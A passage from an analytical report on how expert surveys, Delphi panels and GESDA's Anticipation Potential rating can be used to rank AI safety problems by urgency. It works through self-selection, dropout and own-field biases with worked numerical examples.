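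An agreed text can also show public support from experts at rival companies or governments, which a private ranking can't. If a project needs those rivals to cooperate, this support may be more useful than a precise score. Contributors to the 2026 edition included people from competing American and Chinese companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei.

### Better answers or only closer ones?

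Experts' answers usually move closer together in later rounds, but this doesn't prove that the experts have learned anything. The five experts in the first example answered 2, 3, 3, 4 and 10 years, with a mean of 4.4. If each of them moved halfway to the mean, the answers would become 3.2, 3.7, 3.7, 4.2 and 7.2. The spread would halve, but the mean would still be 4.4 and no more accurate than before. An interval calculated from the new answers would also be half as wide, so the panel would look twice as precise without any new information.

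*Delphi Critique* describes Delphi results as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus", and also criticises the method for vague questions and snap judgements. Bolger and Wright are more sympathetic to the method, but they too find that anonymity does not remove the pressure towards consensus. An expert who sees that most of the panel disagrees with her may change her answer for that reason alone.

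Experimental results are more encouraging. Rowe and Wright compared people who answered again without feedback, people who saw the group's averages, and people who saw the others' reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth, and their accuracy improved most. In Rowe and Wright's later tally of published experiments, Delphi panels beat the average of separate answers in 12, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they won in five, lost in one and tied in two.

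On balance, feedback seems to improve accuracy, and reasons probably help more than averages. But many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, where someone in the group may know the answer. Feedback is likely to help more with estimates of preparation time, where one expert may have built something similar, than with need dates, because nobody on a panel knows when AI will be able to defeat a particular safeguard.

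Saeri and colleagues gave their panel both reasons and numbers, a practice the evidence supports. However, their main results don't compare the rounds, so readers can't see how far the panel moved or whether its intervals narrowed because people converged. The raw data are public, so somebody could check. Agreement can also rise without anyone changing their mind if the people who drop out are mostly dissenters.

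Organisers can test the effect of feedback on their own panel by showing half the experts the panel's reasons between rounds and asking the other half to answer again without them. If both halves change their answers equally, the reasons made no difference. Publishing the first answers next to the final ones takes even less work, and lets others check later which were more accurate.

### Which format to choose

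The choice of method depends mainly on how long the list is and why the experts are likely to disagree. For 60 or 100 items, a one-round survey is the only realistic first step, because few people will write reasons for that many.

A Delphi fits the next stage if the experts live far apart, or if some are so senior that others would defer to them in person. It is also better for sensitive subjects. An employee of an AI company may be willing to say anonymously that the company's safeguards will take four years, but not in front of a competitor. Its drawback is the time it takes. Saeri and colleagues needed three months for their rounds, which is half the lead time of a problem six months away.

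For a handful of problems that need actual dates, IDEA is probably the best choice, particularly when experts from different fields each know one step of the work. The tests of IDEA are the most relevant because they include forecasts of real events, and groups can use it remotely. A causal graph is worth adding when the plan is to wait for a sign. An open workshop with no scoring works well at the beginning, when the organisers are still finding out what belongs on the list. A negotiated text works best near the end, if the plan needs the support of the people who sign it.

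## Anticipation ratings

The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) calculates an anticipation rating called Anticipation Potential for each topic on its Science Breakthrough Radar, an online chart it has published since 2021. According to GESDA's *The Anticipation Summit*, the Radar draws on more than 2,400 scientists from over 90 countries and covers 42 topics.

The method is interesting for AI safety because it asks researchers about dates, which published safety rankings mostly leave out. But in the current version a later date raises the score, so anyone who uses it to rank problems by urgency will score later problems as more urgent.

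### From workshop to survey

Each topic begins with an online workshop of two to four hours, where an academic chair brings together leading researchers from the topic's four sub-fields. GESDA asks them beforehand which breakthroughs may lie ahead, what obstacles researchers must overcome, and when they might do so over the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

The organisers' writers turn the discussion into a short brief that keeps the conflicting views rather than seeking a consensus, and the participants edit it before the chair approves it. This can preserve an unusual opinion that a median would hide. But the horizons in the published briefs have no probabilities attached, so a reader can't tell whether one participant or nearly all of them expected a particular breakthrough within ten years.

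A survey then reaches many more researchers. GESDA (2022) reports contacting 8,680 experts and receiving 743 replies. It puts the response rate at about 6.3%, although those numbers give 8.6%. The 2022 Radar had 28 topics, so if each person answered about one topic, there were about 27 answers per topic. The survey of AI safety research by O'Brien and colleagues had about five ratings per area.

Before answering, respondents now read about the four sub-fields and the main developments that the workshop anticipated in each. This helps them rate the same thing, but it may shift their dates towards the workshop's. Organisers who copy the method could test for this by giving half the respondents only the sub-field definitions.

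### The formula

The score has four parts, and each counts for a quarter:

| Part | What researchers judge |
|---|---|
| Impact on research, *R* | Whether advances could help other fields, change the field's own foundations, open new areas of research, or bring separate phenomena under one explanation |
| Impact on people, societies and the planet, *H* | Whether advances could alter human nature and identity, how people live together, or their relationship with the planet |
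| Timespan, *T* | When major advances will arrive, from "now" to "beyond 25 years" |
| Openness, *O* | Whether the field still has several possible directions, unsettled theories, and methods that researchers can extend |

GESDA averages the first two parts to get the significance of possible advances and the last two to get the potential for action now. It then averages those two results:

Anticipation Potential = ½ × [(*R* + *H*) ÷ 2 + (*T* + *O*) ÷ 2] = (*R* + *H* + *T* + *O*) ÷ 4

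Each sub-field gets a score in this way, and the topic's score is the average of the four.

Some safety problems would score low on this formula whatever their dates. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, researchers rate interpretability at 0.8 for impact on research, 0.6 for impact on people, societies and the planet, 0.5 for timespan and 0.8 for openness, which gives it a score of 0.68. They rate the security of model weights at 0.2, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.3 on the same criteria, because it would open few new areas of science, and engineers already know much of what to build. It scores 0.39, even though they expect it to affect the world more.

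Giving research impact this much weight makes sense on a chart of scientific breakthroughs, and GESDA adds that researchers are best placed to judge it. A funder who wants to prevent harm has less reason to care whether a security module changes the foundations of computer science. The impact ratings also cover both good and bad effects. A new medicine and a new weapon could both transform society, so a high score doesn't show how much harm an advance could do.

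A different difficulty is that a problem can score low on openness and still need a lot of work. Judging by the Singapore Consensus, work on AI-generated sexual abuse images would score low because the science is fairly mature, although companies and governments still have plenty to do.

### A later date raises the score

In a hypothetical example, two safety problems both score 0.8 for significance and 0.6 for openness, but researchers expect one to become pressing in five years and the other in 25. GESDA names the steps on its timespan scale without giving their values, so this example uses assumed values of 0 for "now", 0.25 for five years, 0.5 for ten years, 0.75 for 25 years and 1 for anything later.

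For the problem due in five years, the potential for action is (0.25 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.425, and the final score is (0.8 + 0.425) ÷ 2 = 0.61. For the problem due in 25 years, the potential for action is (0.75 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 0.675, and the final score is 0.74, so the later problem ranks first. If the timespan scale were reversed, the two scores would swap.

The nearer problem would score only 0.71 even if researchers raised its significance to 1, the highest possible value, so greater significance alone would not change the result here.

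This is deliberate. GESDA states that the metric "measures scope for action, not urgency", and explains that a longer horizon means less urgency but more scope for action. Diplomats have good reason to care about scope, because rules for a technology are easier to agree on before companies have built products and governments have chosen sides. A ranking by urgency might bring the subject to their attention only after most of the choices were gone.

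But Ord's 2014 argument about nearsightedness supports the opposite conclusion. A field with a 25-year horizon leaves room for many actions, but today's planners may be unable to tell which of them are useful. The formula accounts for the extra room but not for this lack of knowledge.

The steps are also too coarse for much of AI safety. For example, AI company heads' estimates of two to five years for human-level systems fall between the first two steps on the scale. Averaging can also hide dates. If two sub-fields are due now and two after more than 25 years, the average timespan is 0.5, which looks like ten years, although none of them is due then.

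### Which advance has the date?

GESDA asks when major advances in a field will happen. *The Value of Science Anticipation*, also from GESDA, explains that the Radar deliberately covers only the breakthroughs themselves. In a safety field, "major advance" could mean two very different things.

For sandbagging, one expert might answer "five years" because she expects models to become good at it by then, while another might answer "25 years" because he expects a reliable test for it by then. Their average on the assumed scale is 0.5, which again corresponds to ten years, a date neither of them gave. If both are right, the test will arrive 20 years after the danger, which is a far more important finding than any average.

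Whether a longer timespan should score higher or lower depends on what the experts were estimating. A longer timespan is a reason to wait if it refers to when the danger will arrive, but a reason to start early if it refers to when the problem will be solved, because the work is slow. Scoring longer timespans higher would therefore make some sense if every expert were dating the solution. Even then, the estimates would include any years before serious work begins, which preparation time leaves out. Organisers who borrow the metric should ask for the two dates separately.

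### Adding preparation time

Once experts have estimated both lead time and preparation time, the organisers can replace the timespan part with a rating based on slack, which is the lead time minus the preparation time and shows how soon work has to start. One simple scale gives 1 for zero or negative slack, 0.75 for five years, 0.5 for ten, 0.25 for 25 and 0 for anything longer, with linear interpolation between these values.

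The table applies three versions of the score to four invented problems. All four still have 0.8 for significance and 0.6 for openness. The first two versions treat lead time as the timespan.

| Problem | Lead time | Preparation time | Later dates score higher | Earlier dates score higher | Start date included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 years | 1 year | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| B | 5 years | 5 years | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
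| C | 25 years | 15 years | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| D | 25 years | 24 years | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.79 |

The adapted score puts B and D at the top, where a planner would want them. Reversing GESDA's scale would put A and B first, even though A can wait four years and D can wait only one. Neither direction of the scale can separate A from B, or C from D, because the problems in each pair differ only in how long the work takes.

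The score is still an average, so a high value on one component can offset a low value on another. For example, if two problems both have a significance of 0.8, one with 25 years of slack and an openness of 1 scores 0.71, while one that has to start today but has an openness of only 0.2 scores 0.70. The organisers should therefore publish the latest start date beside the score, and consider dropping openness unless they can explain why an unsettled field deserves priority.

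GESDA's workshops could provide some of the information needed, because participants already discuss the obstacles in their field and when researchers might overcome them. A workshop on AI safety could ask participants to put the obstacles in order, say how long each would take with a stated number of people, and mark those that can't be tackled until another is overcome. It would need participants who know about adoption, such as engineers at AI companies or officials who buy software.

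GESDA holds separate meetings, called Sense-Making Labs, where social scientists and humanities scholars discuss what an advance might mean for society and how decision-makers could respond. Those discussions appear in a separate brief and don't affect the numerical score. For a safety problem, some of that discussion would belong in the estimate of preparation time.

### Earlier versions of the score

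In 2022, researchers answered six questions about when a field would mature, how far it would transform science and industry, how much attention it already had, and how it might affect people, society and the planet. A field scored higher if they expected it to mature sooner.

GESDA converted the expected year of maturity to a score from 1 to 10, with earlier years scoring higher. It reversed the score for awareness so that neglected fields scored higher. The average of timing, awareness and transformational effect made up 75% of the total, and the effect on people, society and the planet made up the other 25%. Timing therefore counted for a quarter of the total. It has the same weight today, but later years now score higher.

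The timing part of the 2022 formula favoured near developments, which was in tension with one of GESDA's aims for the score. In an early introduction to the Radar, GESDA presented the score as a way to overcome the habit of putting today's trends ahead of more distant developments that may matter more. Distant fields had to make up the difference in other parts of the score, and the reward for low awareness often helped them.

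In some early results, the two parts had opposite effects. Researchers expected no major breakthrough in quantum biology for two decades, but GESDA judged the field worth more attention, partly because so few people had noticed it. In human genetics, researchers expected gene therapies and diagnostics to have broad uses within five to ten years, and these already had plenty of attention. They expected genetic enhancement to take another 20 years to become mainstream, and GESDA concluded that it needed considerably more attention.

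Ocean stewardship had the highest score on that list. Researchers expected it to mature in 10 to 15 years, gave it and decarbonisation the joint highest rating for environmental impact, and reported little awareness of some of the work it needed.

An awareness rating could be useful in AI safety, where a neglected problem may lack trained specialists and so take longer to solve. But it would be a weak substitute for asking about preparation time, because a problem can be well known and still have nobody building a solution.

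By 2024 the score had different components. GESDA (2024) described them as the uncertainty of breakthroughs over the next 25 years, how transformative they would be, and the opportunity for countries to act together now. A field scored well if all three were high. Timing was no longer a named component.

In the 2026 edition, published in October 2025, GESDA kept this description and also wrote that the score helped show where researchers feel "an urgency to anticipate" changes. The current methodology rules out urgency as a meaning of the score, brings back timing, and makes uncertainty more specific with questions about a field's directions, theories and methods.

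The table sets out what each version favoured:

| Version | Fields that scored high | Effect of a later date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Close to maturity, transformative and little known | Lowers the score |
| 2024 and 2026 editions | Uncertain, transformative and open to joint action by governments | No separate part for timing |
| Current methodology | Significant, distant and unsettled | Raises the score |

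GESDA presents the current score as comparable from year to year, which is reasonable as long as the formula stays the same. The formula differs between these versions, so comparing scores across them would be misleading. On the assumed scale, a field five years from a breakthrough would get 0.75 for timing under a rule that favours early dates and 0.25 under today's rule. The change of rule alone would lower its total by 0.125, even if no researcher had changed their mind. Anyone who cites a score should also give the edition.

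### How the Radar treats AI

The AI topic has four sub-fields: the future of generative AI, world-modelling and embodied AI (systems that learn how the physical world behaves and act in it), AI for science, and AI foundations. Researchers score sub-fields, and safety has no score of its own because it isn't one of the four. GESDA's *Artificial Intelligence* calls safety and alignment with human values "paramount" for public trust, and the briefs for individual sub-fields mention both.

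Researchers see generative AI as transformative but already mature, with well-known and relatively clear effects. GESDA explains that this limits its score. The researchers place significant advances in world-modelling close to ten years away and consider them highly uncertain. They think AI for science has the greatest need for international cooperation.

Of these results, the score for generative AI is the most awkward for a safety planner. Generative AI includes today's language models and the agents built on them, which testers have to evaluate and companies have to oversee now. Their maturity lowers the score because it leaves less room to shape the technology, but it also means that any missing safeguard is already late. The commentary still refers to maturity and awareness, which were parts of the 2022 score, so it isn't clear how much each current part contributed.

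GESDA's *AI foundations* places early work on building ethical and safety constraints into the design of AI systems at the five-year horizon. It places the point when models with built-in alignment to human values become standard only at the 25-year horizon.

Aligned models would become standard around 2050. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, so if they had to be standard by then, they would be about 12 years late. The comparison is rough, because the leading companies can use a method long before it is standard everywhere. The brief on generative AI puts practical use of "ethical alignment mechanisms" at the ten-year horizon, two or three years before Ord's date. Neither brief defines alignment precisely enough to tell whether these mechanisms would be adequate for the systems that exist in ten years.

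Some of the horizons may also be too long. GESDA places AI systems that generate and test theories by themselves at the 25-year horizon. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study already did this in 2026, although only on narrow problems. A planner who relied on the 25-year figure might leave such agents out of an estimate of preparation time.

GESDA (2025) cites an earlier success, saying that its 2021 Radar anticipated conversational AI a year before ChatGPT became popular. Identifying the subject was useful, but a planner also needs to know when the researchers expected it to arrive. If anticipating the subject is enough, a five-year forecast would count as a success even though the product arrived after one year, and anyone who relied on the date would have been four years behind.

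A Radar-style exercise for safety could use four sub-fields, such as dangerous-capability tests, agent oversight, interpretability and weight security. Researchers would have to give each one a date and a score.

### The external review

GESDA commissioned an outside review of the Radar in July 2025. Stephen Toope, who heads the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, chaired a committee of ten that included university presidents, a philosopher and a Sony executive. According to GESDA (2025), the committee set out to examine how robust and flexible the method was, beginning with a private workshop in October where it heard from a United Nations official and scientists who had worked on the Radar.

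The committee held its main meeting in February 2026. It considered five subjects: the choice of topics, how well the method identifies future breakthroughs, the Radar's ability to respond to new ideas, its format, and its engagement with researchers. GESDA reports that the review produced a series of recommendations but doesn't list them, so readers can't tell from its account how the committee judged the method.

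The current formula differs from the one described in October 2025, before the committee's main meeting. The committee may have prompted the change, but GESDA doesn't say so. It credits Edouard Machery, a professor at the University of Pittsburgh, with helping to develop the metric.

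## How self-selected panels bias the ranking

People choose whether to take part in a survey, Delphi or anticipation rating, and which questions to answer. This self-selection can bias a ranking even if every panellist is honest and knows the subject, because the people who answer may think differently from those who don't.

An expert's estimate counts only if they enter the field, get onto the invitation list, reply, choose to rate the item, and stay until the last round. The table shows how each of these five filters could distort estimates of lead time and preparation time. The directions of bias in the table come from reasoning, and nobody appears to have measured them for safety problems.

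| Filter | Effect on lead time | Effect on preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the field | Too short, because people who expect danger soon have more reason to join | Too short, because people pick problems they think they can solve |
| Getting onto the list | Too short on a list of risk specialists, perhaps too long on a list of academics | Too short on a list of researchers, who see little of adoption |
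| Replying | Too short if worried people reply more readily, too long if company staff stay away | Too long if the people with the best AI tools stay away |
| Choosing items | Too short if specialists see their own problem as pressing | Too short if they are enthusiasts, too long if they dwell on the obstacles |
| Staying to the end | Too close to the majority view | Too close to the majority view |

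### Who enters the field

Someone who thinks dangerous AI is 60 years away has little reason to spend a career preventing it, so people who do will tend to expect the danger sooner than equally able colleagues who work on something else. That doesn't make them wrong. Some joined because they had studied the evidence and found it alarming, but a questionnaire can't distinguish them from people who were alarmed before they studied it.

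The Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues came almost entirely from this group. Of the 272 panellists, 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than experts in general, but they didn't measure the difference.

Estimates of preparation time can be biased at this stage even without vanity or wishful thinking. Suppose two problems would each take six years to solve. New researchers make independent guesses about both, normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of two years, and each researcher joins the field that looks faster. The lower of two such guesses averages 6 − 2/√π, or about 4.9 years, and the higher averages about 7.1. So specialists in both fields think, on average, that their own problem will take about two years less than the other, although nobody favoured either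 field before choosing.

The error is larger where people know less. Suppose guesses about the first problem have a standard deviation of three years and guesses about the second have a standard deviation of one year. The specialists then put the first problem at 3.7 years and the second at 5.7. A planner who asked each group only about its own problem would conclude that the less understood problem is two years quicker. If everyone in both fields estimated both problems, both averages would be six years.

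### Who is on the invitation list

O'Brien and colleagues built their invitation list mainly from published papers, so it favors people who have done relevant work. But a neglected problem has few papers and so supplies few names, and someone who writes papers may never have tried to get a company to install the result. Experts chosen this way will therefore probably underestimate the preparation time needed after the research.

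Saeri and colleagues recruited part of their panel through nominations, which can also narrow the range of views. People are likely to nominate colleagues they respect, and they may respect those who agree with them. If so, a panel recruited this way will show more agreement than there is in the field.

Who is on a panel can change the dates it forecasts. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues found that respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did. Of the panellists who told Saeri and colleagues their region, 8% said Asia. If a panel asked about such dates went from 8% to 40% Asian-educated and the 11-year gap held, the change in membership alone would make its average date about three and a half years earlier.

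Professional background also matters, though less. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, AI experts and roboticists answered almost the same question in a separate 2017 survey. Their median dates were four and eight years later, respectively, than that of the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. But when AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two in 2023, those from the original two had very similar opinions to the whole sample.

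Unlike the panels of risk specialists, a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence wasn't limited to people who study AI risk. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, 67% from people whose main affiliation was academic and 19% from people in corporate research. About a fifth of the respondents were students. Many respondents valued older approaches to AI. Of those who answered the questions about reasoning, 62% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic.

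People who think today's systems lack an essential ingredient will probably give later need dates. University researchers, who seem to expect less help from AI than company researchers do, may also give longer preparation times. A panel like AAAI's could therefore report more lead time than a panel of risk specialists, and neither would represent the whole field. The Decoder's headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* applies the AAAI result to AI researchers in general, but the 475 responses came mainly from academics and mainly from North America, so they can't support that claim.

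Some organisers try to avoid these problems by inviting the most respected people. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this idea by asking experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, then comparing the predictions with the actual scores. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their predictions were a poor guide to who did. The questions had answers that the researchers could check, so the study doesn't directly test forecasts of events many years away. It still gives organisers a reason not to fill a panel with the most respected experts.

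### Who replies

When the response rate is low, the views of people who don't reply matter more than the views of those who do. Let *r* be the share of invited people who reply, *R* their average answer, and *N* the average the others would have given. The panel's average then differs from the average for everyone invited by (1 − *r*)(*R* − *N*).

The AI Impacts surveys had response rates of 21% in 2016 and 15% in 2023, when 2,778 people replied out of 18,459 with working email addresses. If the people who didn't reply to a survey with a 15% response rate would have given preparation times averaging two years longer than those who did, the survey's average would be 1.7 years too low. Doubling the response rate to 30% would only cut the error to 1.4 years if the gap between the two groups stayed the same.

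AI Impacts left the survey's content and goals out of its 2016 invitation so that people with strong views about AI's future wouldn't be especially tempted to open it. The 2023 invitation was also deliberately vague. After the 2016 survey, the researchers compared 406 respondents with a random sample of 399 people who hadn't replied, and found only small differences in citation counts, seniority, gender and country of origin. Grace and colleagues looked for response bias again in 2023 and, where they checked, found none large enough to affect the results much.

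Other checks did find differences between respondents and non-respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents to a 2019 survey were more likely to work in universities and had a lower h-index, a measure of how much a researcher has published and how often others cite that work. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which appears to draw on the same survey, describes a check of 446 non-respondents and calls the skew towards academics a common bias in surveys of AI talent. Neither paper treats the overall bias as a serious concern.

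Such comparisons can rule out some explanations, but they mostly cover researchers' careers, while the concern is that people who choose to take part may hold different opinions from those who don't. Two researchers of the same age, country and citation count can disagree completely about whether AI is dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* acknowledges that unmeasured differences could still have biased its results.

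*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which Müller and Bostrom tried to find out what non-respondents thought. One conference speaker had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and complained that it showed no understanding of AI's failures. If many sceptics reacted like that, the survey's dates would be too early. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from a conference on the philosophy of AI and 17 from a list of highly cited AI authors, and pressed them by personal email to reply.

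Only three of the 28 answered. The two highly cited authors expected human-level AI earlier than both the mean and the median of those in their group who had already answered. The conference participant's date was earlier than the mean but later than the median. These answers don't support the concern that sceptics stayed away, but three are too few to settle the question, and the most determined sceptics may well have been among the 25 who still didn't answer.

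The way organisers describe an exercise can also attract people with particular attitudes. *Hybrid Panels* (2026) reports a survey asking whether people would join a panel combining human participants and AI. Those who said they probably would averaged 3.63 on a scale of attitudes to AI, where higher scores are more positive, compared with 3.13 for those who said they probably wouldn't. The respondents weren't a panel of AI safety experts, and they only stated an intention. But a safety elicitation that advertises AI assistance could put off people who distrust AI. Those who still join might expect more help from AI and give shorter preparation times.

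### Which items they choose to rate

AAAI let respondents choose their topics. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, 36% answered those for the *AI Perception vs. Reality* chapter of AAAI's report, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, which studies agents that act in the physical world.

Of those who answered on embodied AI, 74% said the subject was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and 75% agreed that embodiment was important for the future of the field. The chapter warns that this group selected itself. Only 31% of all respondents answered on the topic, so the share of all respondents who consider embodiment important could be anywhere from 23% (31% × 75%), if everyone who skipped the topic thought it unimportant, to 92%, if they all thought it important.

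The AAAI chapter on reasoning is less careful. It says the AAAI community seems to agree strongly that reasoning is important. But almost half the respondents skipped the topic, and 79% of those who answered said reasoning was relevant to their own research.

In the survey of safety research by O'Brien and colleagues, 52 of the 53 respondents rated at least one research area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. The researchers describe this as broad optimism and a strong signal for funders. But respondents had chosen categories that matched their expertise, and specialists can probably find a promising area in their own field whether or not the field has merit. The result would be more persuasive if respondents had been equally hopeful about areas they didn't work in.

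When experts choose which items to rate, each item also gets a different panel. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 120 people rated dangerous capabilities and 34 rated environmental harm. The average estimated chance of catastrophe, even with pragmatic mitigations, was 12% for both risks, so they appear equally serious. But nobody can tell from the averages whether the 34 know things about AI's environmental effects that the other experts don't, or are the people who worry about them most.

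### How specialists judge work close to their own

Own-field bias is the tendency of specialists to rate their own field differently than equally informed outsiders would. Studies of research funding show that this bias can raise or lower their ratings.

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li studied almost 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. She treated reviewers as close to an applicant if they had cited the applicant's earlier work. Permanent members of a review committee have more influence than temporary ones, so she compared applications with the same number of close reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them. An additional close permanent member raised an application's chance of funding by roughly 2%, even after she allowed for research quality.

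Li also found that these reviewers were better at distinguishing strong applications from weak ones, and that the benefit of their knowledge slightly outweighed the harm from their bias. She estimated that excluding them would lower the quality of the research that the institutes fund by 2–3%. This is a serious objection to excluding specialists from a panel.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, perhaps because they noticed faults that people from other fields missed.

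The settings could explain the difference. Li's reviewers knew who the applicants were and met to discuss them, so they could speak up for their own area. The evaluators in the experiment worked alone and didn't know whose proposals they were reading. But both studies concern individual proposals, and an expert may think most proposals in her field are poor while believing the field deserves far more money.

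*The over-optimism among experts in assessment and foresight* (Tichy, 2004) analyses something closer to a ranking of safety problems, an Austrian Delphi study of technology in which participants rated their own expertise on each topic. Those who gave themselves the highest ratings were more optimistic than the others about the technology's prospects. They were close to the work and seem to have underestimated how hard it would be to put the technology into practice and get people to use it.

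For safety problems, Tichy's result suggests that specialists will underestimate preparation time, mainly because they overlook adoption. The grant experiment suggests that they may be more cautious when judging a specific piece of work. An organiser could use both findings by asking specialists to find faults in a detailed plan before they estimate how long the whole job will take.

### The case of overreliance

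Saeri and colleagues provide a rare example of one panel judging the same risk, overreliance on AI, in two ways. Overreliance means trusting or depending on AI too much, for instance by becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot or following its advice in a medical emergency. It came eighth when all the panellists could choose three top concerns from the full list of risks, but 20th for severity when only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated each risk.

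The researchers offer two possible explanations for why specialists rated overreliance as less severe than others did. Risks outside a person's expertise may seem especially vivid, or the specialists may have cared about harms that the severity scale didn't fully capture. The difference in ratings alone doesn't show that overreliance isn't very dangerous and that everyone else is too worried.

The scale supports the second explanation. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, damage to democracy and loss of privacy. It leaves out emotional dependence and weaker social ties, although the definition of overreliance that the panellists read mentions both. A specialist could therefore think these effects very serious but be unable to record them on the scale.

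The number of specialists in each risk may also have affected the ranking. Overreliance had 111, or 41% of the panel, while environmental harm had 34. Specialists voted on top concerns along with everyone else. Suppose that 25% of the specialists in any risk choose it as a top concern, and 10% of other panelists do. Then 16% of the panel would choose overreliance and 12% would choose environmental harm, only because overreliance had more specialists.

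Many of the "specialists" were probably rating subjects they followed but didn't work on, since the average panellist claimed relevant knowledge of more than eight of the 24 risks. A risk can move 12 places when both the question and the raters change, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the movement comes from each. A breakdown of the votes by claimed expertise would help to separate the two.

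### Do the biases cancel out?

O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate their own areas, hoping to reduce bias by making it "more uniform across areas". If specialists all overrate their own fields by the same amount, the scores are too high but the order is still right.

This works only if the boost really is the same everywhere. In an invented example, three fields all deserve 3.5 out of 5, but their specialists overrate them by different amounts:

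| Field | True value | Own-field uplift | Score from its own specialists | Score when all three fields rate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 0.2 | 3.7 | 3.57 |
| B | 3.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 3.67 |
| C | 3.5 | 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.80 |

The three fields are equally good, but when specialists rate only their own field, bias alone puts C well ahead of A. If equal numbers of people from each field rate all three, only a third of the raters have a reason to favour any one field, and the gap between first and last falls from 0.7 to 0.23. In general, a field's score is *v* + *sb*, where *v* is its true value, *b* is the uplift its own specialists give it, and *s* is the share of raters who work in it.

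A gap of 0.7 would matter in O'Brien and colleagues' ranking. For an area with a tractability of 4.25, raising the importance rating by 0.7 adds about three points to its promise score, slightly more than the difference between the first- and seventh-place scores.

Nobody has measured the uplifts of different AI safety fields, but there are reasons to expect them to differ. People who choose the field that looks faster will be most over-optimistic where knowledge is poorest, as the example of the two six-year problems showed. Researchers in a field that depends on one or two funders may also feel more pressure to make it appear important. Groups can also differ in how generously they score, as scorers from poorer and richer countries did in the newborn-health exercise.

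Having everyone rate everything creates its own bias when some fields supply more raters than others. Suppose that fields A, B and C all deserve a score of 3.5, but every field overrates itself by 0.5. If A supplies 60% of the raters and B and C supply 20% each, A scores 3.8 and the others score 3.6, so A ranks first only because it has the most raters. O'Brien and colleagues' approach would have worked here, because equal uplifts cancel when each field rates only itself. Averaging the ratings within each group of specialists, and then giving each group's average equal weight, solves the problem.

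The calculation also assumes that outsiders are fair and know enough to judge. They may mark down a field that competes with theirs for funding, or they may all share a mistaken idea about an unfamiliar field, which adding more outsiders wouldn't correct.

When specialists estimate dates, two biases can cancel out in the slack, which is lead time minus preparation time. Suppose a problem has a lead time of six years and a preparation time of four. Its specialists think the danger is closer and the work easier than they are, so they estimate 4.8 and 2.8 years. The slack is still two years, so a planner would not notice either error. But under the earlier lognormal model, with the same spreads and no correlation, their estimates imply a 25% chance of finishing late instead of 30%. The error could be much larger if a planner compared their preparation time with someone else's need date.

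### Who stays to the end

Some participants drop out of studies with several rounds. In Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study, 58 of the 272 experts didn't finish, which is a low dropout rate for a long questionnaire.

People with demanding jobs probably leave a panel first, including company engineers and officials who know the most about adoption. Dissenters may also leave because they tire of explaining themselves. There is no direct evidence that either happens on panels ranking safety problems.

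Suppose the 214 people who stayed gave a risk an 18% chance of causing catastrophe on average, and the 58 who left would have said 8%. The whole panel's average would have been about 16%. A moderate loss like this changes most averages only slightly, but the range of opinion is easier to distort. If three people in a panel of 15 think a job will take ten years and all three leave, the final report may not show that anyone held that view.

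Organisers can check for bias from dropout without collecting new data, by comparing the first-round answers of panellists who stayed with those of panellists who left. They should also continue to show the remaining panellists the written reasons of those who left.

### Remedies and their costs

The 2022 AI Impacts survey went to a randomly chosen half of the authors at two conferences, so the researchers' preferences couldn't affect who received it. But random selection can't reach people missing from the list, and in a small field it may miss the only person who has built the relevant device. A sensible compromise is to invite everyone in small fields and a random sample in large ones. If the organisers also want volunteers, they should record how each person joined and report the volunteers' answers separately.

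Payment helps to bring in people with little interest in the topic, who are often missing from self-selected panels. In 2023, AI Impacts offered $50 to a randomly chosen 5% of its contacts and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone, which would have cost about $139,000 if all 2,778 respondents had claimed it. O'Brien and colleagues are considering payment for a future survey. Payment could also make a panel more academic, because $50 means more to a student than to a senior engineer.

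A payment trial can also reveal bias in the answers. If the paid group has a very different response rate from the unpaid group but gives similar dates, the people who responded only because they were paid probably think much like those who would have responded anyway. If the paid group gives later dates, the unpaid survey was probably missing people with longer timelines.

Getting answers from non-respondents is difficult by email alone. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, three of 28 replied. A better attempt would pay a random sample of non-respondents well to answer two questions, the need date and the preparation time for one problem. If 15% of invited people replied at first and gave an average preparation time of three years, and the follow-up sample averaged five, the best estimate for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 3 + 0.85 × 5 = 4.7 years. This takes money and several weeks, and it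 works only if most of the follow-up sample answers.

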